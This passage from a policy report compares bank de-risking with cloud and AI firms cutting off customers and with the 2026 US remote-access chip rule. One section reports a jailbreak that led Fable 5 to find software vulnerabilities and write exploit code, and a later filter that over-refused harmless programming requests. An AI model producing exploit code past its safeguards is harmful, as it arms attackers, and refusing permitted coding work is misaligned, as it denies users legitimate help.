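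The result is good evidence that a country-wide label can reduce payments to everyone in that country. However, the decline took a year or more to appear, and in some of the tests greylisted countries had begun to differ from the others before they were listed. Swift's counts also don't show the sums involved or whether the missing payments were legitimate, so some could have been laundering that better checks had stopped.

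### The 2014 fine and lost exports

In June 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas received a penalty of $8.9 billion for violating American sanctions against Sudan, Cuba and Iran. It had set aside only $1.1 billion for legal costs, and the previous record penalty, against HSBC in 2012, was $1.9 billion. Borchert and colleagues treat this as the moment when correspondent banks realised how much a bad relationship could cost them. The distribution of business among correspondents in each corridor hardly changed until 2014, then became steadily more concentrated as banks left.

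The timing supports the idea that fear of fines drove some of the withdrawal. But banks were also spending more on compliance staff in those years, largely because of the same fines, so the study cannot separate the effect of that fear from the effect of higher compliance spending. CPMI's figures show links disappearing in every region from 2012, before the BNP Paribas penalty, with the fastest declines several years after it.

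Borchert and colleagues studied how the withdrawals affected exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. In the latest version of their analysis, summarised in *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (Borchert and De Haas, 2024), they matched each firm whose main bank had lost a correspondent with a similar firm whose bank had not. The affected firms were 5.2 percentage points less likely to continue exporting in the short term and 19.8 points less likely after four years. By then, their export revenue was 57 per cent lower than that of the matched firms.

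Some firms made up for lost exports by selling more at home, while others dismissed workers or closed. Small and young exporters suffered most, along with firms whose bank had few correspondents to begin with. *Broken Relationships*, by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues (forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*), reports that the damage was large enough to reduce countries' exports of the affected products. In a wider comparison of 17 countries, export growth was 8 percentage points lower where many correspondents had left than where few or none had, and import growth fell by 24 points more.

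These are the strongest results on the harm from withdrawal because they come from comparing similar firms. They assume that the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way, and the exports of both groups did follow similar paths before the withdrawals. However, the 2023 version had information about lost correspondents from only 23 banks. If those banks had other problems that also hurt their customers, the estimates would be too high, although the researchers tried to control for this using the health of local banks.

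When countries adopt stricter standards against money laundering, some of the trade they lose may be trade that governments want to stop. Lee, Fracassi and Roukny, in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, used the staggered dates of FATF's assessments to estimate the effects of adopting such standards. Trade between pairs of countries fell by 4 per cent, mostly in goods that criminals often use to move money by misstating prices or quantities. Foreign investment rose by 8 per cent, and the authorities detected 37 per cent more money-laundering cases, although there was no measurable effect on fraud or on drug and human trafficking. But the small manufacturers and traders in the study by Borchert and colleagues lost business because of what happened to their banks, and nothing in the results suggests that they were laundering money.

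### The Pacific and the Caribbean

The Pacific lost a larger share of its links than any other region. In Melanesia, which includes Fiji, Papua New Guinea and Vanuatu, 63 per cent of all links and 76 per cent of dollar links disappeared between 2011 and 2022. The average Melanesian country had direct links with 59 other countries in 2011 and 29 in 2022. Micronesia had only 23 links left in total. CPMI's counts do not identify the banks that left.

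Most payments seem to have continued through other banks. Fiji and Vanuatu sent and received more payments in 2022 than in 2011, in both number and value, so the remaining correspondents must have taken on the business. Tonga's payments rose in number but fell by a third in value. The greater danger is that more banks will leave. Melanesia lost 27 per cent of its dollar links in 2021 alone and another 14 per cent in 2022, and an island with one remaining correspondent depends entirely on that bank's commercial plans.

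Rice and colleagues found that sending remittances cost more in places with fewer correspondent banks. Remittance costs fell in most countries despite the withdrawals, but every country where they rose had also lost correspondents. This does not prove that the losses caused the increases, since remote countries with small markets, such as the islands, would be expensive to serve anyway.

In the Caribbean, the number of links fell by 52 per cent between 2011 and 2022, and the average country went from dealing directly with 35 others to 19. The 10 per cent fall in 2022 was the region's largest annual fall since the series began, while most of the world was losing links more slowly.

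The consequences varied widely between countries. Jamaica lost almost half its links, yet its number of payments nearly tripled. Belize's payments fell by more than a quarter in both number and value, so customers may have lost access to some services. The British Virgin Islands, an offshore financial centre, lost 76 per cent of its links. Some of that loss was probably intended, since governments had been trying to make it harder to hide money in such places. The regional total covers both Jamaican shopkeepers and the owners of anonymous shell companies, but a regulator would want to protect only the shopkeepers.

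According to Rice and colleagues' summary of the World Bank's later report on eight countries, *The Decline in Access To Correspondent Banking Services in Emerging Markets* (2018), local banks and money transfer companies managed with fewer and sometimes more expensive correspondents, and the effect on the wider economy was limited. This is reassuring for middle-sized countries, but less so for small islands that have few correspondents to lose.

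### Somali remittances

Somalia depended on money from relatives abroad for more than a quarter of its national income around 2015, according to research that Rice and colleagues cite. Somalis abroad commonly send money through transfer companies, which need bank accounts in the countries where they collect it. Collin and colleagues describe reports that many such companies in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia lost their accounts because banks wanted to reduce their exposure to regulators.

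AUSTRAC, the Australian agency that monitors financial transactions, found that remittances from Australia to Somalia and five Asian countries declined in 2014 and 2015, and blamed de-risking. However, AUSTRAC could count only transfers that companies reported to it. If a family began sending cash with a traveller or using an unregistered dealer, the official figures would fall even though the money still arrived, and investigators would no longer see it.

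Researchers have only indirect evidence of how much money moved into such channels. Rice and colleagues note that most countries received more remittances in 2018 than in 2012 despite losing correspondent banks, and suggest that some of this money may have travelled outside the banks. They also found that more $100 notes went to countries with a reputation for corruption. Neither pattern proves that people switched to cash because a bank had turned them away. Remittances could have risen because more people were working abroad, and people in badly governed countries may want dollars as savings. Many people believe that de-risking moves money to where regulators cannot see it, which is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect well.

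### New partners in emerging Europe and Central Asia

The evidence on where lost business went is better for the former communist countries. In the survey by Borchert and colleagues, the share of correspondents that were based in the United States and Germany fell from 73 per cent in 2013 to 60 per cent in 2019. Banks from other countries replaced some of the lost relationships, but payments then passed through more intermediaries and cost more. Respondents that kept their access paid on average 35 per cent more for it in 2019 than in 2017.

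Some of the replacement correspondent banks came from Russia and Austria, according to *How the Withdrawal of Global Correspondent Banks Hurts Emerging Europe* by Borchert, De Haas and colleagues. A banker quoted in Global Trade Review's *The new iron curtain* said that banks in Central Asia and the Caucasus had been getting their dollars through a Russian bank and lost that access after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

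CPMI's count of links from Central Asia rose by 14 per cent in 2022, and its count of dollar links by 18 per cent, even though some banks lost the correspondent they relied on most. Banks there may have opened several small accounts to replace one important Russian one, or trade may have shifted to the region as companies stopped dealing with Russia. A tally of refused cloud customers could mislead in the same way if a developer lost one large provider and signed up with three small ones.

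### Attempts to slow the withdrawals

The FSB coordinated the international response through a four-part plan. As *Closing the loop* (2020) describes it, international organisations would study the decline, clarify what regulators expected, help the affected countries improve their supervision, and give correspondents better tools for checking respondents.

FATF first issued clarifications, stating in 2015 and 2016 that correspondent banks need not vet their customers' customers. These had no obvious immediate effect. In Asia, Europe and Oceania, the steepest annual fall of the whole period came in 2017. Banks may have needed time to change their procedures, or doubted that examiners would be as lenient as FATF.

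Sharing information was meant to make each check cheaper. The Wolfsberg Group released its common questionnaire in 2017, and the African Export-Import Bank launched Mansa, a database of due diligence documents for African institutions, in July 2018. According to Rice and colleagues, more than 400 banks had joined a network for exchanging customer information by 2020, and India's digital identity system had greatly reduced the paperwork for new customers there.

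Withdrawals slowed afterwards. Every region lost links at a lower rate in 2022 than in 2017, though the decline sped up again in several regions in 2020. The shared databases and questionnaires may explain the slowdown, but it could also have happened without them, because banks had by then closed the accounts least worth keeping. Latin America and the Caribbean had access to the same questionnaire as other regions, yet still lost nearly 6 per cent of their links in 2022. A convincing test would compare banks that joined a shared database with similar banks that did not.

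The US Treasury's 2023 strategy recommended that regulators apply consistent standards and train examiners to consider the effects of de-risking. It also suggested that banks look for ways to give charities and money transfer companies longer notice before closing their accounts, according to Orrick. Consistent examination could make banks less afraid of unexpected penalties, and longer notice would give customers more time to find another bank. Neither change would do much to keep an account open if it earns the bank less than it costs to check.

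That problem may call for public money. Borchert and De Haas suggest government-backed trade finance to help exporters whose banks lose a correspondent. For the longer term, they recommend helping respondent banks improve their controls and building central databases that correspondents could use to verify a respondent's customers. A subsidy for vetting small but honest banks would address the gap between revenue and cost more directly, but taxpayers would be paying for checks that the law requires banks to make.

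How regulators define de-risking also affects what they try to fix. Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* explains that the American statute behind the strategy counts a bank as de-risking when it restricts a customer or category of customers "rather than manage the risk", and lists profitability among the possible motives. Dropping a single small bank because it earns too little can therefore count as de-risking under the statute, but it would not under FATF's narrower usage if the correspondent bank had looked at that bank individually. The two definitions would give quite different estimates of de-risking even if everyone agreed on how many accounts had been closed.

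Recent work suggests that the pressure on costs continues. In *Clean Money, High Costs?*, a paper in a Federal Reserve series, Stebunovs (2025) used worldwide data on the price of cross-border payments and found that the risk of money laundering raised prices more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. This fits the view that banks pass the cost of strict rules on to their customers, though high prices do not necessarily lead to closed accounts.

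Figures after 2022 are scarce because CPMI ended its annual review with that year's data. Trade Treasury Payments' *Engineering resilience*, a 2026 trade-press article, reports that the number of relationships fell more slowly in 2024 and 2025, but that a smaller group of large banks now handles more of the payments. Without a newer public count, it is hard to check either claim or tell whether the Caribbean's losses have continued at their 2022 pace.

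## Cloud and AI companies that cut off customers or countries

Researchers can use Swift's records to count the links that correspondent banks closed. Cloud and AI companies publish no comparable figures, so the evidence about their refusals comes from individual decisions that became public. The five below date from July 2025 to November 2026. In each, a company judged a single customer, applied a rule to a whole category, or obeyed a government order.

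| Decision | Kind | Who decided | Who lost service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nayara Energy, July 2025 | Individual judgement, prompted by sanctions | Microsoft | One Indian oil refiner, for a matter of days |
| Israeli military unit, September 2025 | Individual judgement | Microsoft | One unit, for some of its subscriptions |
| Ownership rule, September 2025 | Category rule | Anthropic | Companies with majority owners from China and other unsupported regions |
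| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Government order | US Department of Commerce | On paper, foreign nationals; in practice, every user, for almost three weeks |
| 51 per cent demand, autumn 2026 | Category rule, as reported | Nvidia | Potentially, new Chinese customers of foreign cloud firms |

### Judging a single customer

Microsoft suspended its services to the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy soon after the European Union included the company in its sanctions against Russia on 18 July 2025. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of Nayara, which has about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity and 7 per cent of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. Employees lost their email and Teams, Microsoft's messaging program (Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*). Nayara said it had also lost access to its own data,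 although it had paid for its licences in full (The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025).

Microsoft had to decide whether European sanctions applied to its services for a customer in India. It did not have to investigate who owned Nayara, because the EU had sanctioned the company by name. According to Outlook Business, Nayara told the Delhi High Court that it had received no notice and that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension. In a statement quoted in WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025), Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions.

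Microsoft restored all of Nayara's services at the end of July, just before the court was due to hear the case, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). Nayara credited the court's "prompt intervention" and said the judges had closed the case in its favour (WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute*, 2025). Because the services were already back, the outcome is weak evidence of whether Microsoft had read the sanctions correctly. Microsoft may have found that the law allowed more than it first thought, or it may have wanted to avoid a court fight.

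Refusing a customer that can sue is costly, as the lawsuit suggests, but the earlier formula for keeping or dropping a customer treats refusal as free. Nayara had money for lawyers, a court in its own country and a good argument that the public would suffer, all of which a small start-up would probably lack.

In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so the company opened a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Smith, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, 2025).

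Microsoft searched its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without reading the ministry's files. Evidence in those records about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services supported parts of the Guardian's account. Cloud providers can therefore sometimes learn enough to act without reading a customer's data.

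However, the journalists had provided the lead. Smith acknowledged that some of their sources had information that Microsoft could not get because of its commitments to customer privacy. A storage bill shows how much data a customer keeps and where, but not that the data consists of phone calls. Without the article, Microsoft might have had no reason to look at those bills. Even with it, the company took almost six weeks to reach a decision.

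Microsoft disabled only specified subscriptions and kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel. Late the week before, it had told the ministry what it had found, according to Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. This approach resembles the lesser steps that FATF urges correspondent banks to take before closing an account. In a letter published in October, Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International and other groups asked Microsoft to go further and suspend all business that contributed to serious abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies.

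### Refusing by ownership or nationality

In September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned companies controlled by owners from regions it does not serve, including China, wherever the companies operate. It already refused to serve customers in those regions, but some companies from there had kept using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The ban includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions (Anthropic, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). It also covers customers who buy Claude through another firm's cloud, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

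Indirect ownership is hard to judge. Suppose a Chinese company owns 80 per cent of a holding company in Dubai, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Chinese company 48 per cent of the software firm, just under the limit. But the Chinese company controls the software firm through the holding company, so the general ban on Chinese control should still apply. To enforce the rule, Anthropic would have to trace the whole chain of ownership, and a customer determined to hide its owners could open a false account instead.

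Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It also feared that these companies would use Claude's answers to train competing models (distillation). If the danger comes from the law of the owner's country, checking each customer's conduct would not remove it. This is a better argument for barring a whole category of customers than the cost of vetting, which drove many banks' withdrawals. But the rule is broad enough that a Chinese-owned hotel in Singapore that uses Claude to answer guests' emails loses access along with a rival AI laboratory, and Anthropic's announcement mentions no exemption or appeal.

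Nvidia's reported rule is more unusual because it sets a quota. On 3 November 2026 the Financial Times, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia had told its data centre partners to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies. The demand applied only to new contracts, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Sales staff and regional teams passed it on by word of mouth. Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026) noted that Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report and that it is unclear whether the demand was mandatory.

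Nvidia does not deal directly with the Chinese developers who rent its chips abroad. It can still influence who rents them, because cloud firms that want its next generation of chips need to stay on good terms with it. This makes a chip maker with repeat customers a stronger checkpoint than one that sells to each buyer only once.

However, the quota is a poor way to oversee frontier AI. If it applied to a new site with 100,000 H100 chips, the operator could rent 49,000 of them to a single Chinese developer, which could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier. Yet the operator of a site with 1,000 chips would have to turn away a Chinese university that wanted 500. Operators would also have a strong incentive to give their limited Chinese share to their most profitable customers, whether or not those were the safest. The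 remote access rule, which took effect later that month, limits the amount of compute instead of the share.

Stan also reported that China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the demand and hoped for a "non-discriminatory business environment". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* reported that Nvidia did not appear to have put the policy in any official document, so a refused customer would have little to contest.

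### An order against foreigners that cut off everyone

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners for cyberdefense. On 12 June, the US Department of Commerce sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

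Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, although the order was aimed at foreigners. It left its other models running. Better identity records could have let it cut off fewer people, but collecting them would have meant asking an enormous number of people for proof of nationality, which raises the privacy problem that CDT had identified in Commerce's 2024 draft.

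The order also affected people who had no account with Anthropic, because other companies had built the models into their own products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for any internal tool or automated system that sent requests to the models. The law firm described the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

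#### What prompted the order

Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned of their report. The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said its tests showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

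Amazon part-owns Anthropic and rents compute to it, yet research by Amazon's staff led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's best models, so a financial interest in a developer does not always stop the provider from raising problems. But Amazon also sells competing models, and its researchers found the flaw by sending prompts to Fable 5, which any user could have done, rather than by monitoring Anthropic's use of rented chips.

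#### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a company that a particular export now needs a licence. It has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment, according to Just Security. Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited two powers, one over exports for military intelligence in certain countries and another over emerging technologies essential to national security. The first was an odd basis for the order, which covered foreigners from every country.

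A harder question was whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner types a prompt and receives an answer. The export regulations treat the release of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a user of Fable 5 never receives the model's parameters or source code, so calling this a release is a considerable stretch, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might copy much of the model's ability through distillation, but the regulations do not treat potential access alone as a release.

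Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, because some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology. But he doubted that using a model remotely counted as an export, and noted that the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to fill that gap. A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June.

#### How the order ended

Commerce allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, with access returning the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99 per cent of the time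 but refused harmless programming requests more often.

Anthropic got its models back through negotiation, with no published test to pass. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional hearing in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies (S&P Global, 2026). A large developer can bargain with the Commerce Department this way, but Anthropic's users had to wait for the result.

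### Where customers turned

Nayara used Rediff, an Indian company, for email while it waited to get its Microsoft services back. Temporarily replacing email is much easier than moving a model or a large store of data.

The June order worried companies that depend on American AI. *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*, from the trade publication Risk.net, reports that foreign banks were looking for additional suppliers because they feared another sudden loss of access and wanted to control their costs. Some European regulators had privately raised concerns about relying on too few providers.

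Executives from several large European companies discussed the same problem at a conference in Paris that June. Siemens said it used Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba alongside American and European ones, and Renault also used models from several countries, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國AI管制催化歐洲企業轉向多角化佈局 防範供應鏈風險* (2026). They described models they were already using only days after the order, so they must have begun diversifying before it. The French telecoms company Orange said the restrictions showed why Europe needed AI services it controlled. It compared running a Chinese model on its own machines to buying a painting in China and taking it home, since no data goes back to China.

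Refusals can weaken oversight if they lead customers to run open-weight models on their own servers. Anthropic can watch for misuse of Claude and cut off the user, but when a company runs an open-weight model itself, outsiders may not know what it does with it. This may be harmless at Siemens or Orange, but customers with something to hide can do the same.

Downing (2026) wrote in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Chinese developers were finding it harder both to rent chips abroad and to buy permitted ones, and that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. That price suggests that some buyers whom legitimate suppliers refuse will pay heavily to avoid the checks.

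Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*, 2026). Moving servers to Europe would not be enough to prevent another order like the one in June, because Commerce addressed that order to the company, not its data centres. China has gone further towards self-sufficiency by banning foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. The ban came about a year before the report on Nvidia's quota, so it cannot have been a response to that report. There is little public evidence so far that governments have bought domestic cloud capacity because of any of these five decisions.

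### How common refusals are

Five publicised cases cannot show how often cloud and AI companies refuse customers. Nayara's case became public because it sued, and the Israeli unit's because journalists had investigated it. Anthropic announced its ownership rule itself. A start-up that never hears back from a provider's sales team has no reason to publicise this, and may not know why it was refused. In theory, small customers in countries with a risky reputation will be refused most often, and they are also the least likely to make the news.

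Microsoft cut off part of a customer's service using only business records, and restored a whole company's service within days. Anthropic's response to the June order shows that a restriction on one group can end up applying to every user when a company cannot tell its users apart. But no cloud provider in the five cases vetted a frontier developer, found a problem and withdrew the developer's compute, which is the action that Egan and Heim's scheme depends on. Providers may have done so privately, or the occasion may never have arisen.

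To measure de-risking, researchers would need cloud providers to report how many applications they received, refused and later reconsidered, broken down by country, customer size and reason. Researchers could then check whether refusals rose after a new rule, and whether providers also turned away customers the rule did not cover. They could start more cheaply with a survey like the World Bank's in 2015, if they asked each provider how many customers it had refused, not just whether it had refused any.

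## The November 2026 US rule on renting AI chips abroad

The remote access rule is the closest thing so far to a test of the banking model in cloud computing. It makes data centres outside the United States, and the companies that sell them advanced chips, responsible for finding out whether a customer belongs to a company in China. Those that get it wrong can lose their supply of American chips, much as a respondent bank can lose its dollar account. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, so researchers can compare how companies behaved before and after that date.

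It is an imperfect test because banks vet respondents so they can keep serving the honest ones, whereas Commerce designed this rule to keep a whole category of customers from getting large amounts of compute without a licence. The rule can therefore show whether intermediaries can trace their customers' owners and whether they refuse more business than the law requires, but not whether they can tell a careful AI developer from a reckless one.

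### From shipping chips to renting them out

American law already required a licence to send an advanced chip to a company based in China, but not to rent that company a chip located in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside export controls, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese developer that could not import Nvidia's best chips could lawfully use them in a Malaysian data centre.

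The bureau released the new rule on 16 November. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it said that the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipments, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never before seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written itself.

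In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), Commerce attached a condition to the chips themselves. Some news reports said that the rule turns renting a chip into an export, but it does not. A company needs a licence to export an advanced chip, ship it from one foreign country to another or transfer it within a foreign country if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of compute to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China and, for this purpose, Hong Kong. The condition applies wherever the data centre is, whether in Germany or Malaysia.

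Under US export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and officials can infer this knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A data centre operator therefore gains little by not asking who its customers are.

The condition stays with the chip after the sale. If a Malaysian operator bought 1,000 chips to serve local banks, lost that business and offered the chips to a Chinese developer, it would then need a licence, even though the chips were already in its building. According to Morrison Foerster, the condition applies to whoever holds the chips, including companies that took no part in the original purchase, and still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made product.

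Operators that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The American government has limited power over a company in Johor, the Malaysian state with the most data centres, but that company will need new chips within a few years. The bureau plans to judge applications case by case. It also commented on whether earlier deployments for Chinese customers were lawful, so operators could face trouble over past business, though Morrison Foerster considers those comments contestable.

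The condition does not cover chips that never leave the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A Chinese developer could therefore need a licence in Malaysia for something it could do in Texas without one. The Remote Access Security Act, still before the Senate, would give Commerce clearer power over that kind of access.

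### Which customers count

Most cases should be easy. If a customer is a subsidiary of a large Chinese technology company, the company register will usually show it. The earlier example, in which a Chinese company controls a Singapore software firm through a Dubai holding company, is also fairly clear under this rule, because the provider looks for the ultimate parent and does not have to multiply ownership percentages.

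A developer is harder to classify if it has moved its head office from Beijing to Singapore and has no parent company because its founders own the shares themselves. If the managers and most of the engineers are still in Beijing, the cloud provider has to decide where the headquarters really is. Correspondent banks face a similar question when they check that a respondent bank has "meaningful mind and management" in the country that licensed it. They can ask the respondent's supervisor, but a cloud provider usually has nobody to ask.

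Providers must also look beyond the facts that trigger a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", which covers any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed places. If a provider discovered that a Chinese fund owned 10 per cent of a Thai start-up, it could go on serving the start-up, because that stake alone would not make the start-up's headquarters or parent Chinese. But the provider would now have a Chinese connection on file, and it might drop a small customer rather than explain that file to an investigator later.

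The rule covers compute that a Chinese company gets indirectly, and in this respect it is stricter than the banking standard. FATF has told correspondent banks that they need not vet their customers' customers. But suppose Dell ships servers to an operator in Johor, which leases them to a cloud firm in Singapore, which rents them to a developer in Shanghai. Dell would have to consider a developer three steps away, because it needs a licence if it knows the compute will end up there. That may be reasonable for a large order, where the buyer's business plan will often name the main tenant. It is much less realistic if the operator finds its tenants after the servers arrive.

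"Commercial recommender systems", such as those online shops and social media companies use, are exempt because the bureau does not think they pose the same threat. The exemption protects a good deal of ordinary business, but it depends on what the customer does with the chips. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, both recommends videos and develops large AI models, and the same chips can do either job. A provider would have to trust what ByteDance says about its use of the chips or use some form of workload classification.

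### Four racks of chips

A significant volume of compute means more than 12 million TPP. Some recent Nvidia chips have a TPP of about 40,000, and Nvidia sells many of them in racks of 72.

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 chips

Four full racks hold 288 chips and total about 11.5 million TPP, just under the limit. The estimate of how long 300 chips would take to train a frontier model assumes 16-bit operations and the same 40 per cent efficiency as before.

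Peak speed: 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second

Actual speed: 7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 operations per second

Time for 10^26 operations: 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten and a half years

With 8-bit operations it would take about five years. At the slower speed, the chips would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, just under the 10^25 threshold at which developers must notify the European Commission. A training run the size of GPT-4's would take just over two years at that speed. Commerce has therefore set the limit far below what anyone would need to train a leading model in 2026.

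One good reason for a low limit is that the bureau wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and running a model takes far fewer chips. A few hundred are enough to adapt an open-weight model and offer it to many users. A low limit also makes it harder for a developer to avoid the rule by splitting its work between data centres. To finish a 10^26-operation run in 100 days, a developer would need about 11,600 of these chips, and would have to spread them across about 40 data centres to stay below the limit at each. Those data centres would have to exchange data constantly, and the rule counts the chips in "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

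Still, the operators would have to discover the link. If 40 companies each rented out four racks, each might believe it was serving a small customer. Traffic between the sites could reveal the arrangement, but only to an operator that was looking for it. Egan and Heim's proposal for providers to share information about their customers would help here.

Their threshold counts the total operations a customer performs, whereas the rule counts the capacity a customer can use. Capacity is easier to check because the contract states it before the customer has run anything. But a capacity limit doesn't measure how long the customer uses the chips. A company that rented 400 chips for a weekend would exceed the limit while performing about 7 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of a frontier training run.

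Whether an operator exceeds the limit also depends on how it adds up compute. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 chips in the same building. The operator is at more than three times the limit if all the chips are counted together, but no company is close to it if each is counted separately. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the limit and on how to aggregate compute. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. The firm also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

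### Licences for five more countries

The other main part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever uses them. The bureau considers these countries to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports, which Stan says are monthly.

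An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Johor, while a Malaysian company there needs a licence even if it has never had a Chinese customer. The American company still needs a licence to give a Chinese company more than 12 million TPP, since its exemption covers only the location of the chips. But it can get its servers sooner, which is a large advantage because customers want capacity immediately. Critics of Commerce's 2024 draft who worried about dependence on American providers have more reason to worry about this part of the new rule.

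The rule works somewhat like FATF's greylist, which also attaches a warning to everyone in a country. FATF lists countries after assessing their laws and institutions, and a country can get off the list by fixing the faults FATF identified. The bureau has named five countries and warned others. It plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the export control system or action against individual companies. Those governments now have a strong reason to press their data centres to be cautious.

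The 2026 rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers by risk. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could import advanced chips with few limits, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none. Most other countries, including all five that the 2026 rule names, were in the middle tier. Each had a basic allowance of 790 million TPP until the end of 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s, and companies could import more with special authorisation.

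Industry and several American partners protested, and in May 2025 Commerce announced it would not enforce the rule. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called an early version of the replacement a "cut-down AI diffusion rule". That is a fair description of the five-country licence, which applies the old idea to far fewer places. Under the old middle-tier allowance, a Malaysian operator would at least have known roughly how many chips its country could expect, but the new licence requirement has no published allowance, so the operator has to guess.

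Unlike the Diffusion Rule's tiers, the control on Chinese customers depends on who rents the chips, not where the chips are. A Japanese data centre would have had privileged access to chips under the Diffusion Rule, but under the 2026 rule it needs a licence to rent a fifth rack to a Chinese company. This is closer to how banks are supposed to treat respondents, because it depends on the customer's own circumstances, although nationality is the only one that counts until the bureau considers a licence.

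### What companies and governments did
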